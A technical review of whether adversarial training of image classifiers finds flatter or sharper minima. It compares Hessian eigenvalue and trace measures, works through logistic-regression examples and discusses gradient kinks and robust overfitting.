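# Does adversarial training find flatter minima? The Hessian evidence and robust overfitting

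## Adversarial training, flatness and the question in dispute

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to fool. At each step, an algorithm searches for the small change to a training input that raises the network's loss the most, and the network learns from the changed input. Researchers disagree about whether this flattens or sharpens the loss surface around the network's weights. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, found that adversarial training reduced the eigenvalues of the weight Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves as the weights change. By contrast, Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, found that the loss rose more sharply around the final weights when training used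 larger input changes.

A minimum is usually called flat if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. This definition is too loose to settle the disagreement, because two groups can measure different quantities and call both "flatness".

### The two kinds of training

Write w for all the weights of a network, (xᵢ, yᵢ) for a training input and its label, and ℓ for the loss on one example. Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss small:

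minimize over w: (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Adversarial training puts a maximization inside the average. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each input may move by a perturbation δᵢ no larger than a bound ε, and the network has to do well at the worst permitted point:

minimize over w: (1/N) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(w; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

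The size ‖δᵢ‖ is usually the largest change to any single pixel, so a bound of 8/255 lets every pixel change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. When ε = 0, the two objectives are the same. The clean loss is the loss on unperturbed inputs, and the adversarial loss is the loss on the worst inputs within the bound.

Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a deep network, so practice relies on approximations. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived by treating the loss as a straight line near the input. On that approximation each pixel adds to the loss its own change multiplied by its own gradient, and the best use of the allowance is to push every pixel the full distance ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

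x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(w; x, y))

The method needs only one gradient computation. Changing each pixel raises the loss very little, but an image has thousands of pixels and these small increases add up. The method is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. The worst loss on an example with label y = ±1 is ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

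In a deep network, the linear approximation of the loss is accurate only close to the input. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM inputs with a large ε learned to handle those inputs but had no resistance to a more careful search, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD works as follows.

1. Start at a random point within ε of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
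3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Bring any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the gradient computation a set number of times and train on the last point.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2 brightness levels each, with a bound of 8. A pixel can therefore move up to 14 levels in total, nearly the full width of the 16-level interval allowed. Their wider network correctly classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after twenty. A longer search usually finds worse inputs, as the drop from seven steps to twenty illustrates, so any reported adversarial loss is the loss on the worst inputs that a particular search found.

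### Curvature in weight space

The loss L(w) = ½a(w − 3)², which depends on one weight, has its minimum at w = 3, and its second derivative is a everywhere. If a = 2, moving the weight by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.01. If a = 200, the same move raises it by 1. In both cases, doubling the distance from the minimum quadruples the increase in loss.

The weight Hessian H contains the second derivative of the loss for each pair of weights. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a small move Δ in the weights raises the loss by about ½ΔᵀHΔ. If the move has length r and lies along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, the rise is ½λr², as in the one-weight case. The largest eigenvalue therefore determines the rise in the worst direction, and "sharpness" below means this eigenvalue unless another measure is named. The trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, determines the average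 rise over all directions. In a network with n weights, a random move of length r raises the loss by about r² · trace(H)/(2n) on average.

The largest Hessian eigenvalue and the trace can rank the same two networks in opposite orders. Suppose one network has eigenvalues 100, 1, 1 and 1, and another has four eigenvalues of 40. The first network is sharper by largest eigenvalue (100 against 40) but flatter by trace (103 against 160).

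For a modern network, H is too large to store, but its product with a vector can be computed by backpropagation. Yao and colleagues multiplied a vector by H repeatedly until it converged to the dominant eigenvector, and found the top 20 eigenvalues this way. Most of the published evidence consists of leading eigenvalues like these or plots of the loss along a few directions, and papers seldom report the whole spectrum.

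### Four choices behind the word "flatter"

A claim that adversarial training finds flatter minima is incomplete unless it specifies which variables are perturbed, which loss is measured, whether the adversarial inputs are recomputed as those variables change, and how far from the minimum the loss is measured.

Adversarial training directly encourages the loss to change little when the input changes, but it doesn't directly constrain how the loss changes with the weights. Yao and colleagues illustrate the difference with least squares, where the loss is ‖θx − y‖². Up to a constant factor, the Hessian with respect to the weights θ is xxᵀ, which depends only on the data, and the Hessian with respect to the input x is θθᵀ, which depends only on the weights.

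A linear model with one weight and squared loss shows how much curvature in the weight can differ from curvature in the input. With a target of 1, an input of 0.1 and a weight of 10, the prediction is perfect. The second derivative of the loss is 2 · 0.1² = 0.02 with respect to the weight and 2 · 10² = 200 with respect to the input. If the input is 10 and the weight 0.1, the prediction is still perfect, but the two second derivatives are swapped. One curvature therefore cannot be inferred from the other without further assumptions about the model. Input robustness and weight flatness may well be linked in deep networks, but that link needs a separate argument.

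**Clean loss or adversarial loss.** Each training procedure reduces its own loss. Adversarial training ends, at best, near a minimum of the adversarial loss, where the clean loss generally still has a slope. Standard training leaves the weights even further from minimizing the adversarial loss. A small convolutional network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the standard way on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, correctly classified 99.2% of clean test images but only 6.4% of FGSM images at ε = 0.3. Measuring the flatness of the adversarial loss around such weights means measuring it on a slope rather than near a minimum. Researchers can compare the two networks each on its own loss, both on the clean loss, or both on the adversarial loss, and the three comparisons can give different results.

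**Adversarial inputs fixed or free to change.** Suppose that PGD has found the worst inputs for the present weights. If the weights now move, other inputs may become the worst. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, define sharpness with the inputs held constant:

λ_max( (1/N) Σᵢ ∇²_w ℓ(w; x′ᵢ, yᵢ) )

This is the largest eigenvalue of the fixed-example Hessian. They describe it as standard practice and say they use it to save computation, because the full adversarial Hessian, in which x′ᵢ depends on w, would require differentiating through the whole search for adversarial inputs.

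The distinction makes little difference for the gradient. Danskin's theorem states that, under suitable smoothness, the gradient of the loss at the worst input, with that input held constant, is a valid gradient for the worst-case loss. Adversarial training relies on this at every step, although Mądry and colleagues concede that real networks violate the theorem's assumptions and that PGD only approximates the worst input. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so the gradient of the FGSM loss carries no information about how the attack will change when the weights change.

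No such theorem covers the second derivative, but if the search really found the worst input, holding the inputs constant can only underestimate sharpness, not overestimate it. Let x′ be the exact worst input at the current weights, where the loss at x′ equals the worst loss. After the weights move, the loss at x′ can be no higher than the new worst loss. The true adversarial loss therefore lies on or above the fixed-example loss and touches it at the current weights, so it curves upward there at least as strongly in every direction, wherever both second derivatives exist.

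The Hessian computed with the perturbation held fixed can differ from the Hessian of the adversarial loss, depending on how the perturbation is bounded. In logistic regression with a per-pixel bound, the worst input stays at one corner of a box until some weight changes sign, so the two Hessians agree between sign changes. With a bound on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the worst direction changes with the direction of the weights, so the Hessians differ. In deep networks, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found many maxima, far apart, with almost the same loss. A slight change in the weights could change which maximum is highest, and where that happens the adversarial loss has a kink and no Hessian.

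Hessian eigenvalues describe curvature in an infinitesimal neighbourhood of the weights. Flatness can also be measured by moving the weights a fixed distance and recording the loss. One common measure is the highest loss within a ball of radius r around the weights. For small r, the rise in loss is approximately ½λr², where λ is the largest eigenvalue, but for larger r it can be higher or lower. Another method plots the loss along one random direction. Yamada and colleagues do this for the adversarial loss and search for the worst inputs afresh at every point on the curve. Their plots differ from an eigenvalue computed on fixed examples in that they cover a finite distance and update the inputs. A random direction in a space of millions of weights will almost never line up with the dominant eigenvector, so such a plot follows the trace more closely than the largest eigenvalue.

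In input space too, curvature at a point can fail to predict how a network behaves farther away. Yao and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found an average input curvature on training images of 1.97 with batches of 512 and 3.43 with batches of 32. Under an FGSM attack with ε = 0.02, the large-batch network classified 14% of training images correctly and the small-batch network 49%, although curvature alone would suggest that the large-batch network should resist perturbation better.

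| Choice | One option | The other option | Why the answer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | Input Hessian | Weight Hessian | In least squares one depends only on the weights and the other only on the data |
| Loss | Clean | Adversarial | Each network is near a minimum of its own training loss only |
| Adversarial inputs | Held constant (fixed-example Hessian) | Free to change (full adversarial Hessian) | With exact worst inputs, the fixed version can only understate curvature |
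| Reach | Eigenvalue or trace at a point | Loss rise over a set distance | The two agree only for small moves |

### Why flatness might matter

Interest in flat minima comes from generalization, a network's ability to do as well on new data as on its training data. Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues (2016) revived this interest in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. When they trained networks with large batches, averaging each weight update over many examples, accuracy on new data dropped by as much as 5% and the minima were markedly sharper.

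There are two proposed explanations. In the more visual one, the test loss is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. A shift of 0.1 in the one-weight example above raises the loss by 0.01 at the flat minimum and by 1 at the sharp minimum. The other explanation is older and is based on information. Weights in a flat region need only low precision, so a short message can describe them, and a model with a short description has less room to memorize chance details of the training set.

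Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, proved a connection between flatness and generalization under certain conditions. They split a network into a part that extracts features and a part that acts on them through a weight matrix. Changing the features in proportion to their values affects the output in the same way as a corresponding change to the matrix, so if the loss changes little when the weights change, it also changes little when the features do. Flatness therefore controls the generalization gap if the training data represent the distribution well and labels stay constant in a neighbourhood of each example's features. Constant labels are a reasonable assumption for photographs, and adversarial training makes the same assumption in input space when it keeps the label of a perturbed image. The proof also requires labels without noise and weights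 at a local minimum of the training loss.

The empirical support is broad but uneven. Jiang and colleagues, cited by Yamada and colleagues, compared 40 candidate measures and found that those based on the weight loss landscape correlated best with generalization. The batch-size experiments of Yao and colleagues give weaker support than their headline suggests. In the CIFAR-10 network mentioned above, increasing the batch size from 16 to 2,048 raised the largest eigenvalue on the training loss from 0.64 to 80.18, a factor of 125, while test accuracy fell from 77.7% to 77.3%. The best test accuracy in the series was 79.3%, with batches of 512 and an eigenvalue of 16.88.

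The question of flatness matters more in adversarial training because of robust overfitting, in which performance on adversarial test inputs gets worse while performance on adversarial training inputs keeps improving. If flatness predicts this failure, it is important to know whether adversarial training raises or lowers curvature.

### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised a problem for every flatness measure in raw weight units. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by ten therefore multiplies its output by ten. This means one can multiply the weights before a ReLU by ten and divide the weights after it by ten without changing the function the network computes.

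The smallest case is a network with one weight u before the ReLU and one weight v after it, so its output is v · max(ux, 0). The only training example is x = 1 with target 1, and the loss is the squared error. For positive u and v, the loss is (uv − 1)², which is zero whenever uv = 1. At any such point, the weight Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 2(u² + v²).

The largest Hessian eigenvalue is 4 at u = v = 1 and 200.02 at u = 10 and v = 0.1. The two networks make the same prediction for every input, so they generalize identically, but the second is fifty times as sharp. The trace changes by the same factor here. Sharpness measured over a finite distance also differs, since adding 0.1 to v raises the loss to 0.01 in the first network and to 1 in the second.

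Dinh and colleagues prove the general version. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has another minimum that computes the same function and whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. They also show that the volume of the surrounding low-loss region fails as a measure of flatness, because it is infinite for every minimum at which neither layer's weights are all zero. Curvature in input space also depends on how the input is represented. Storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 divides every input gradient by 255.

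The objection shows that raw sharpness cannot by itself cause or prevent generalization. Whether it also undermines comparisons between networks that people have actually trained is a separate question. Yao and colleagues answer that nobody rescales layers in practice, and that they keep the model the same and vary only the training settings. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, adds that rescaling distorts gradients just as badly as Hessians, yet gradient descent still works well.

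Both replies are somewhat convincing for batch sizes but less so for adversarial training, which can affect the size of the weights. The logistic formula above contains the term ε‖w‖₁ inside the loss, and Goodfellow and colleagues compare its effect to a penalty on large weights. If standard and adversarial training leave layers at systematically different scales, a raw Hessian comparison will partly reflect those scales.

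Normalized measures deal with this by making each perturbation proportional to the weights that it perturbs. In the two-weight example, raise v by a tenth of its own value instead of by 0.1. It goes from 1 to 1.1 in one network and from 0.1 to 0.11 in the other, the output is 1.1 in both, and the loss is 0.01 in both. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, introduced the version now common in this literature, filter normalization. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a convolutional layer. One draws a random direction h in weight space and rescales the part belonging to each filter so that its length equals the length of the filter itself:

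h_filter ← (h_filter / ‖h_filter‖) · ‖w_filter‖

The plot of the loss along h then looks the same for a network and a rescaled copy of it. Petzka and colleagues' relative flatness serves the same purpose. It is a Hessian-based measure that accounts for the size of the weights, but it is computed for only one layer at a time.

Normalization doesn't remove every effect of scale. Granziol points to one that comes from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Larger weights make a correct classifier more confident, which pushes both the loss and its curvature toward zero. A penalty on large weights should therefore make a solution sharper, even when the penalty improves generalization. Granziol tested this with multi-class logistic regression on MNIST, using no penalty and then two increasing strengths. Validation accuracy rose from 93.5% to 94.0% and then 94.1%, while the largest eigenvalue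 of the Hessian rose from 12.3 to 14.2 and then 15.8. The accuracy differences are small, but accuracy rose with sharpness, the opposite of what one would expect if flatter solutions generalized better.

Logistic regression with a single weight w, a single input x = 1 and the label +1 shows the effect. The classifier is correct at weights of 2, 4 and 8, but the second derivative of the loss falls from 0.105 to 0.018 to 0.0003. The decline is still steep when changes are measured relative to the size of the weight, which multiplies these values by w² and gives 0.42, 0.28 and 0.02. A standard network that has driven its clean loss almost to zero can look flat for this reason alone, and an adversarially trained network whose adversarial loss remains well above zero can look sharp. Curvature figures for the two networks are therefore hard to interpret without their loss values.

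## How perturbation strength enters the Hessian

In logistic regression, the worst-case input has an exact formula, and so does the Hessian of the adversarial loss. Because the model has no layers to rescale and its loss is convex, the Hessian formula isolates the effect of the perturbation bound ε on curvature. A larger ε adds curvature in some directions and can remove it in others. The usual summary in the literature, that a larger ε makes the loss sharper, leaves out the second effect.

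### The exact Hessian

Suppose the bound applies to the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The score w·x changes fastest when the input moves along the weight vector, so the worst version of an input with label y = ±1 is x′ = x − yεu, where u = w/‖w‖ is the unit vector along the weights. The loss at that input is

ln(1 + exp(−m)), with m = y w·x − ε‖w‖

The formula is the same as for a per-pixel bound, except that the Euclidean length ‖w‖ replaces the sum of absolute weights. The margin m is positive when the classifier is still correct on the worst-case input.

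Write s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for the logistic function. Then s(m) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label at the worst input, and s(−m) is the probability that it assigns to the wrong one. The gradient of the loss is −s(−m)(yx − εu). Both factors depend on w, so differentiating again produces two terms:

H = s(m)s(−m)(yx − εu)(yx − εu)ᵀ + s(−m)(ε/‖w‖)(I − uuᵀ)

Yamada and colleagues derive this expression in an appendix. For a whole training set, H is the average over the examples.

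The vector yx − εu is the worst input x′ multiplied by its label, so the first term is the ordinary logistic Hessian evaluated at x′. It has a single non-zero eigenvalue, s(m)s(−m)‖x′‖², and ε has two opposite effects on it. It makes the classifier less certain, which raises s(m)s(−m) towards its maximum of 1/4 as long as the margin is positive. But for any example the classifier still gets right under attack, it makes x′ shorter than x, which lowers ‖x′‖².

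The second term exists only because the worst input depends on the weights. The matrix I − uuᵀ removes the part of a weight change that lies along w, so the term adds the same curvature, s(−m)ε/‖w‖, in every direction perpendicular to w. A small perpendicular step of length a lengthens the weight vector by about a²/(2‖w‖). This cuts the margin by ε times the extra length and raises the loss by s(−m)εa²/(2‖w‖), consistent with an eigenvalue of s(−m)ε/‖w‖. In *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) calculate that when the weights turn, the worst input turns with them at a rate of ε/‖w‖.

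The fixed-example Hessian, which holds the adversarial inputs constant, contains the first term and omits the second.

### Two weights and one example

In this example, the input is x = (2, 0) with label y = 1, and the weights are w = (1, 0). With these values, the first term acts along w and the second acts perpendicular to it. The figures below are calculated from the formula, not taken from any paper.

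| ε | Adversarial loss | Curvature along w | Curvature perpendicular to w | Largest eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.420 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.336 | 0.091 | 0.336 | 0.427 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.197 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.466 |
| 1.5 | 0.474 | 0.059 | 0.566 | 0.566 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Between ε = 0 and ε = 1, the largest eigenvalue falls from 0.420 to 0.269, while the trace rises from 0.420 to 0.466. The perturbation therefore appears to flatten the loss if sharpness is measured by the largest eigenvalue, but to sharpen it if measured by the trace. The weights are the same in every row, and only the loss has changed.

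The largest eigenvalue reaches its minimum, about 0.23, near ε = 0.90. At that point the perpendicular curvature overtakes the curvature along w, and beyond it sharpness rises with ε. Whether increasing ε raises or lowers sharpness therefore depends on the range of ε.

More input dimensions widen the gap between the two measures. Padding the input and the weights with zeros to 784 entries, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, doesn't change the largest eigenvalue. But the perpendicular curvature now appears in 783 directions instead of one, and the trace becomes 0.42 at ε = 0, about 72 at ε = 0.5 and about 211 at ε = 1. A small random move in weight space therefore raises the loss about 500 times as much at ε = 1 as at ε = 0, even though the sharpest direction has become flatter.

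### Curvature that the fixed-example Hessian omits

In the table, the fixed-example Hessian has only the curvature along w, which falls at every step, from 0.420 to zero, while the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian ends at 1.000. The two differ because the worst input changes with the weights. At ε = 1 and weights (1, 0), the worst input is x′ = (1, 0). Moving the weights sideways to (1, 0.1) leaves the score on that input at 1, so its loss stays the same, but the loss on the new worst input is higher by 0.0013.

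The full Hessian can never have less curvature than the fixed-example Hessian, in this model or any other. None of the papers discussed here states this, but it follows from the fact that the adversarial loss never falls below the loss on the old worst inputs and equals it at the current weights. For any small move Δ in the weights, wherever both Hessians exist:

Δᵀ H_full Δ ≥ Δᵀ H_fixed Δ for every Δ

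The three largest eigenvalues of the full Hessian are therefore each at least as large as the corresponding eigenvalues of the fixed-example Hessian, and so is the trace. In logistic regression, the two matrices differ by exactly the perpendicular term.

This reasoning assumes that the attack finds the exact worst-case input. With PGD, a new search at the moved weights may return an input with a lower loss than the old input gives there, and then the inequality can fail. The reasoning also compares two Hessians of the same model, so it doesn't imply that two models rank the same way under both.

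The gap between the fixed-input curvature and the true curvature depends on how sharply the loss peaks at the worst input. Suppose that, near a worst input inside the ball, the loss is ½aθ² + bθz − ½cz², where θ is a change in one weight and z is a change in the input. With the input fixed at z = 0, the curvature in θ is a. The loss is highest at z = bθ/c, and substituting this gives ½(a + b²/c)θ², so the true curvature is a + b²/c. If a = b = 1 and c = 0.1, the fixed-input curvature is 1 and the true curvature is 11. This calculation was also done for this report. The larger curvature applies only to small changes in the weight, because larger changes push the worst input to the edge of the ball.

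Kanai and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for general models. They infer from it that flattening the loss with respect to the input, which makes c small, can make the gradient with respect to the weights change faster. The bound is suggestive but weak evidence for this, because it is only an upper limit on how fast the gradient changes, and training that lowers c may well lower b too.

### Two theorems that sharpness grows with ε

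Yamada and colleagues prove that the loss around trained weights gets sharper as the Euclidean perturbation bound grows, on the premise that the gradient is zero for each training example separately. They read this condition as yx = εu. The first term of the Hessian then vanishes, the margin is m = 0, and s(−m) is one half, which leaves

H = (ε/(2‖w‖))(I − uuᵀ)

The eigenvalue along w is zero, and all the others equal ε/(2‖w‖). If two models have weight vectors of equal length, the one trained with the larger ε has larger nonzero eigenvalues.

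The premise yx = εu is hard to accept. It requires every input to have length ε and lie on the line through the weight vector. The perturbation, which also has length ε, then moves each input to the origin, where the classifier gives both labels a probability of one half. The last row of the table above shows this case, with ε = 2 and an input of length 2. Worse, the theorem compares models trained at two values of ε, but one dataset cannot satisfy the premise for both, because its inputs do not change length.

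The premise also does not hold in the accompanying experiment, in which Yamada and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The largest perturbation they allowed had a Euclidean length of 1, while an image with 100 white pixels on a black background has a length of 10. Even at the largest bound, the classifier got 99.49% of the perturbed training images right, so the perturbation was clearly not cancelling the images.

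The gradient can also vanish if the weights grow without limit while every margin stays positive, because s(−m) then goes to zero. This is possible when a line or plane separates the two classes with more than ε to spare on each side. Both terms of the Hessian then go to zero too, whatever the value of ε.

The conclusion may still be right, since the top three eigenvalues in the experiment rose almost linearly with ε, as the theorem predicts. The general formula explains this rise better than the theorem does. Its second term, averaged over the training set, is ε/‖w‖ times the mean probability of the wrong label, and Yamada and colleagues checked that ‖w‖ hardly changed with ε. But the second term can't be the whole explanation, because they also found a nearly linear rise under a per-pixel bound, where that term is absent as long as no weight changes sign. The first term must have produced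 the rise in that case.

The experiment gives little support to the further claim that this sharpening harms generalization. Accuracy was higher on perturbed test images than on perturbed training images at every Euclidean bound; at ε = 1, it was 99.62% on test images and 99.49% on training images. Yamada and colleagues attribute this to early stopping and point to the absolute size of the difference, which was 0.06 percentage points at ε = 0 and 0.13 at ε = 1, but a difference in favour of the test images is poor evidence of a generalization problem.

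Liu, Salzmann and colleagues had earlier proved, in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), that for logistic regression the curvature of the adversarial loss rises with ε in every direction, provided the classifier gets all perturbed inputs right. They compare the losses for two values of ε at the same weights, whereas Yamada's group compares weights from separate training runs.

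The proof sets ‖w‖ = 1 before differentiating because the length of the weight vector doesn't affect which label the classifier picks. But the length does affect the loss, so treating it as a constant removes every effect that ε has through ‖w‖. The resulting Hessian is s(m)s(−m)xxᵀ, which uses the original x instead of x′. For the example with x = (2, 0), its largest eigenvalue is 0.420, 0.597 and 0.786 at ε = 0, 0.5 and 1. The correct values are 0.420, 0.336 and 0.269. The theorem is therefore wrong about the direction of the change for the actual adversarial loss, even though the example meets its conditions.

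### Curvature at a real minimum

A fair test of the claim about training needs weights that minimize the average adversarial loss, with a new minimum for each ε. A small dataset is enough to do this, again as a fresh calculation. Let nine examples in ten have yx = (2, 0) and the tenth have yx = (−2, 0), as if someone had given it the wrong label. The mislabelled example stops the weights from growing without limit. The loss is convex and symmetric in the second weight, so at the minimum the second weight is zero, and for the bounds tabulated below the first weight w₁ solves

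0.9(2 − ε) s(−(2 − ε)w₁) = 0.1(2 + ε) s((2 + ε)w₁)

| ε | Length of w | Adversarial loss | Largest eigenvalue, fixed-example | Largest eigenvalue, full | Trace, full | Largest eigenvalue, full, times ‖w‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.325 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.435 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.439 | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.448 | 0.359 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.583 | 0.257 | 0.452 | 0.709 | 0.300 |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.690 | 0.345 | 5.31 | 5.65 | 0.104 |

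Adversarial training finds a sharper minimum with each increase in perturbation strength if sharpness is measured by the trace. The result is different for the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian, which is slightly lower than in standard training at the weakest perturbation and much higher at the two stronger ones. All three adversarially trained solutions are flatter than the standard one if sharpness is measured by the fixed-example Hessian.

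The last column matters because the weights shrink as ε grows. Filter normalization moves the weights by a set fraction of their length, which multiplies the curvature by ‖w‖². On that scale, the largest eigenvalue falls throughout as ε grows. Filter normalization rescales the direction of the move and leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't make the weight vectors of different models equally long, contrary to what Yamada and colleagues argue. Their eigenvalue of ε/(2‖w‖) therefore becomes ε‖w‖/2, which grows with ε only if the weights don't shrink too fast. The weights barely shrank in their experiment, so the objection is less serious there than in this small dataset.

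The jump to 5.31 at ε = 1.5 occurs because the perpendicular curvature has ‖w‖ in its denominator and the weights approach zero as ε grows. It has little to do with how well the classifier generalizes. Once ε reaches 1.6, the length of the average of yx, the best weight vector is exactly zero and the classifier ignores its input. Raw sharpness can be arbitrarily high just below this threshold. Liu and colleagues prove that a large enough bound also makes zero weights optimal for linear classifiers with three or more classes.

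A dataset with two distinct points is enough to refute any general claim that larger perturbations must lead to sharper minima in logistic regression, or that they must lead to flatter ones, if the claim doesn't specify how sharpness is measured. It doesn't show how often each pattern occurs in practice.

### Adversarial and random perturbations

Perturbing the inputs at random sharpens the loss far less than perturbing them adversarially. Yamada and colleagues give both a theorem and an experiment for this. The theorem concerns noise that shifts each input coordinate by a random amount between −ε and ε. As the loss on every example approaches its minimum, all Hessian eigenvalues go to zero. Shortly before that, when each example still has a small residual loss κ, the Hessian is approximately

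κ · (average of xxᵀ + (ε²/3) I)

Random noise therefore does add curvature, equally in every direction, but the small factor κ multiplies it.

In the experiment on zeros and ones, training accuracy was between 99.88% and 99.89% with random noise of Euclidean length up to 1, compared with 99.49% with adversarial perturbations with a bound of 1. Plots also showed a much flatter loss around the trained weights with random noise than with adversarial perturbations.

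Most of the difference is geometric. In 784 dimensions, a random vector of length ε typically has a component of about ε/√784 = ε/28 along the weight vector. An adversarial perturbation of the same length lies entirely along the weight vector, so it changes the margin about 28 times as much. It also always reduces the margin, while random changes partly cancel over the training set.

The experiment supports the contrast better than the theorems do, because part of the theoretical difference comes from comparing two different limits. Yamada and colleagues consider a gradient that vanishes because the loss goes to zero for random noise, but because the perturbation cancels the input for adversarial perturbations. If the classes are far enough apart, adversarial training can also send its loss to zero, and its Hessian then goes to zero as it does for random noise.

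### Jumps in the gradient

The analysis so far assumes that the worst-case input changes smoothly with the weights. If it jumps, the gradient of the adversarial loss can jump too, and the Hessian is undefined at weights where that happens.

Liu and colleagues bound the size of such jumps for any model that meets three conditions. A change in the weights may change the loss by at most L_θ times the size of the change. It may change the gradient with respect to the weights by at most L_θθ times its size. And a change in the input may change that same gradient by at most L_θx times its size. Under these conditions, for any two settings of the weights θ₁ and θ₂,

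‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εL_θx

The proof splits the change in gradient into two steps. The first step keeps the worst input for θ₁ fixed and moves the weights from θ₁ to θ₂, which changes the gradient by at most L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. The second step replaces that input with the worst input for θ₂. Both inputs lie in the same ball of radius ε, so they are at most 2ε apart, and the replacement changes the gradient by at most 2εL_θx. As θ₁ approaches θ₂, the first bound shrinks to zero but the second stays the same.

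Liu and colleagues illustrate this with one weight θ, an input of 1 and the loss ln(1 + exp(θx)). The worst input is 1 + ε for positive θ and 1 − ε for negative θ. The slope at θ = 0 is half the input, so it jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 when ε = 0.6 and from −0.1 to 1.1 when ε = 1.2. This jump creates a kink in the loss. When ε = 1.2, the loss decreases towards θ = 0 from both sides, so the minimum is at the kink. The gradient is not zero on either side, so gradient descent with a constant step size goes back and forth across the kink.

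No second derivative describes such a minimum. With ε = 1.2, moving θ from 0 to 0.01 raises the loss by 0.011, as much as a smooth minimum with a second derivative of about 220 would. For a move to 0.001, the equivalent second derivative is about 2,200. The apparent sharpness grows without limit as the move shrinks. An eigenvalue computed slightly to one side of the kink does not reflect the kink. Liu and colleagues nonetheless use the leading Hessian eigenvalues as a local estimate of how fast the gradient changes, and report that these eigenvalues rise with ε in trained networks. Their estimate covers only the smooth part of the gradient's change.

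Kanai and colleagues object that the inequality allows the gradient to jump but doesn't prove that it does. The inequality allows the worst input to cross the whole ball however little the weights move. If the worst input instead moves at most C times as far as the weights do, the gradient changes by at most (L_θθ + C·L_θx)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, so it doesn't jump. In a linear classifier with a Euclidean bound, C is ε divided by the smallest length of the weight vector considered. The adversarial loss is then smooth everywhere except at w = 0.

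With a per-pixel bound, the same classifier has a kink wherever a weight changes sign, because the worst value of that pixel switches from one end of its range to the other, a distance of 2ε. Consider a pixel that is black, with value zero, in every training image. The clean loss doesn't depend on its weight, so the clean loss is perfectly flat in that direction. The adversarial loss does depend on it. With a per-pixel bound, moving the weight away from zero in either direction raises the loss in proportion to the distance, which gives a V-shaped minimum. With a Euclidean bound the minimum is a rounded bowl, with the curvature of the perpendicular term. Training itself favours the kink here, since zero is the best value for that weight. (The comparison follows directly from the two loss formulas, though neither group draws it.)

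For deep networks, Kanai and colleagues prove only that the adversarial loss is locally smooth. If the worst input lies strictly inside the ball at a well-defined peak of the loss, it moves smoothly with the weights. The same holds on the surface of a Euclidean ball, under a similar condition. Their method doesn't extend to the surface of a per-pixel box, because it has corners and edges. They also concede that a network may have several peaks and that the highest one can change from one update to the next, so the loss can have kinks even under a Euclidean bound. They agree with Liu and colleagues that the adversarial loss is non-smooth more often than the clean loss, but disagree about whether the original inequality showed it.

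Kinks matter for the Hessian evidence because they mean a trained network may not sit at a smooth minimum. Liu and colleagues extend their argument to stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a sample of the data. Over a long run, the true gradient shrinks towards zero on a smooth loss, but for the adversarial loss their inequalities guarantee only that its root-mean-square size is eventually at most about 4εL_θx. Where a sizeable gradient remains, curvature alone doesn't determine how the loss changes nearby.

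### Approximate smoothness and generalization

Theorists have turned the possible jumps into a condition of their own. A loss f is η-approximately β-smooth if

‖∇f(θ₂) − ∇f(θ₁)‖ ≤ β‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + η

Ordinary smoothness is the case η = 0. The inequality of Liu and colleagues has this form, with β = L_θθ and η = 2εL_θx. The definition comes from Xiao and colleagues, who used it in 2022 to study why adversarial training overfits, according to *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of robustness to random perturbations.

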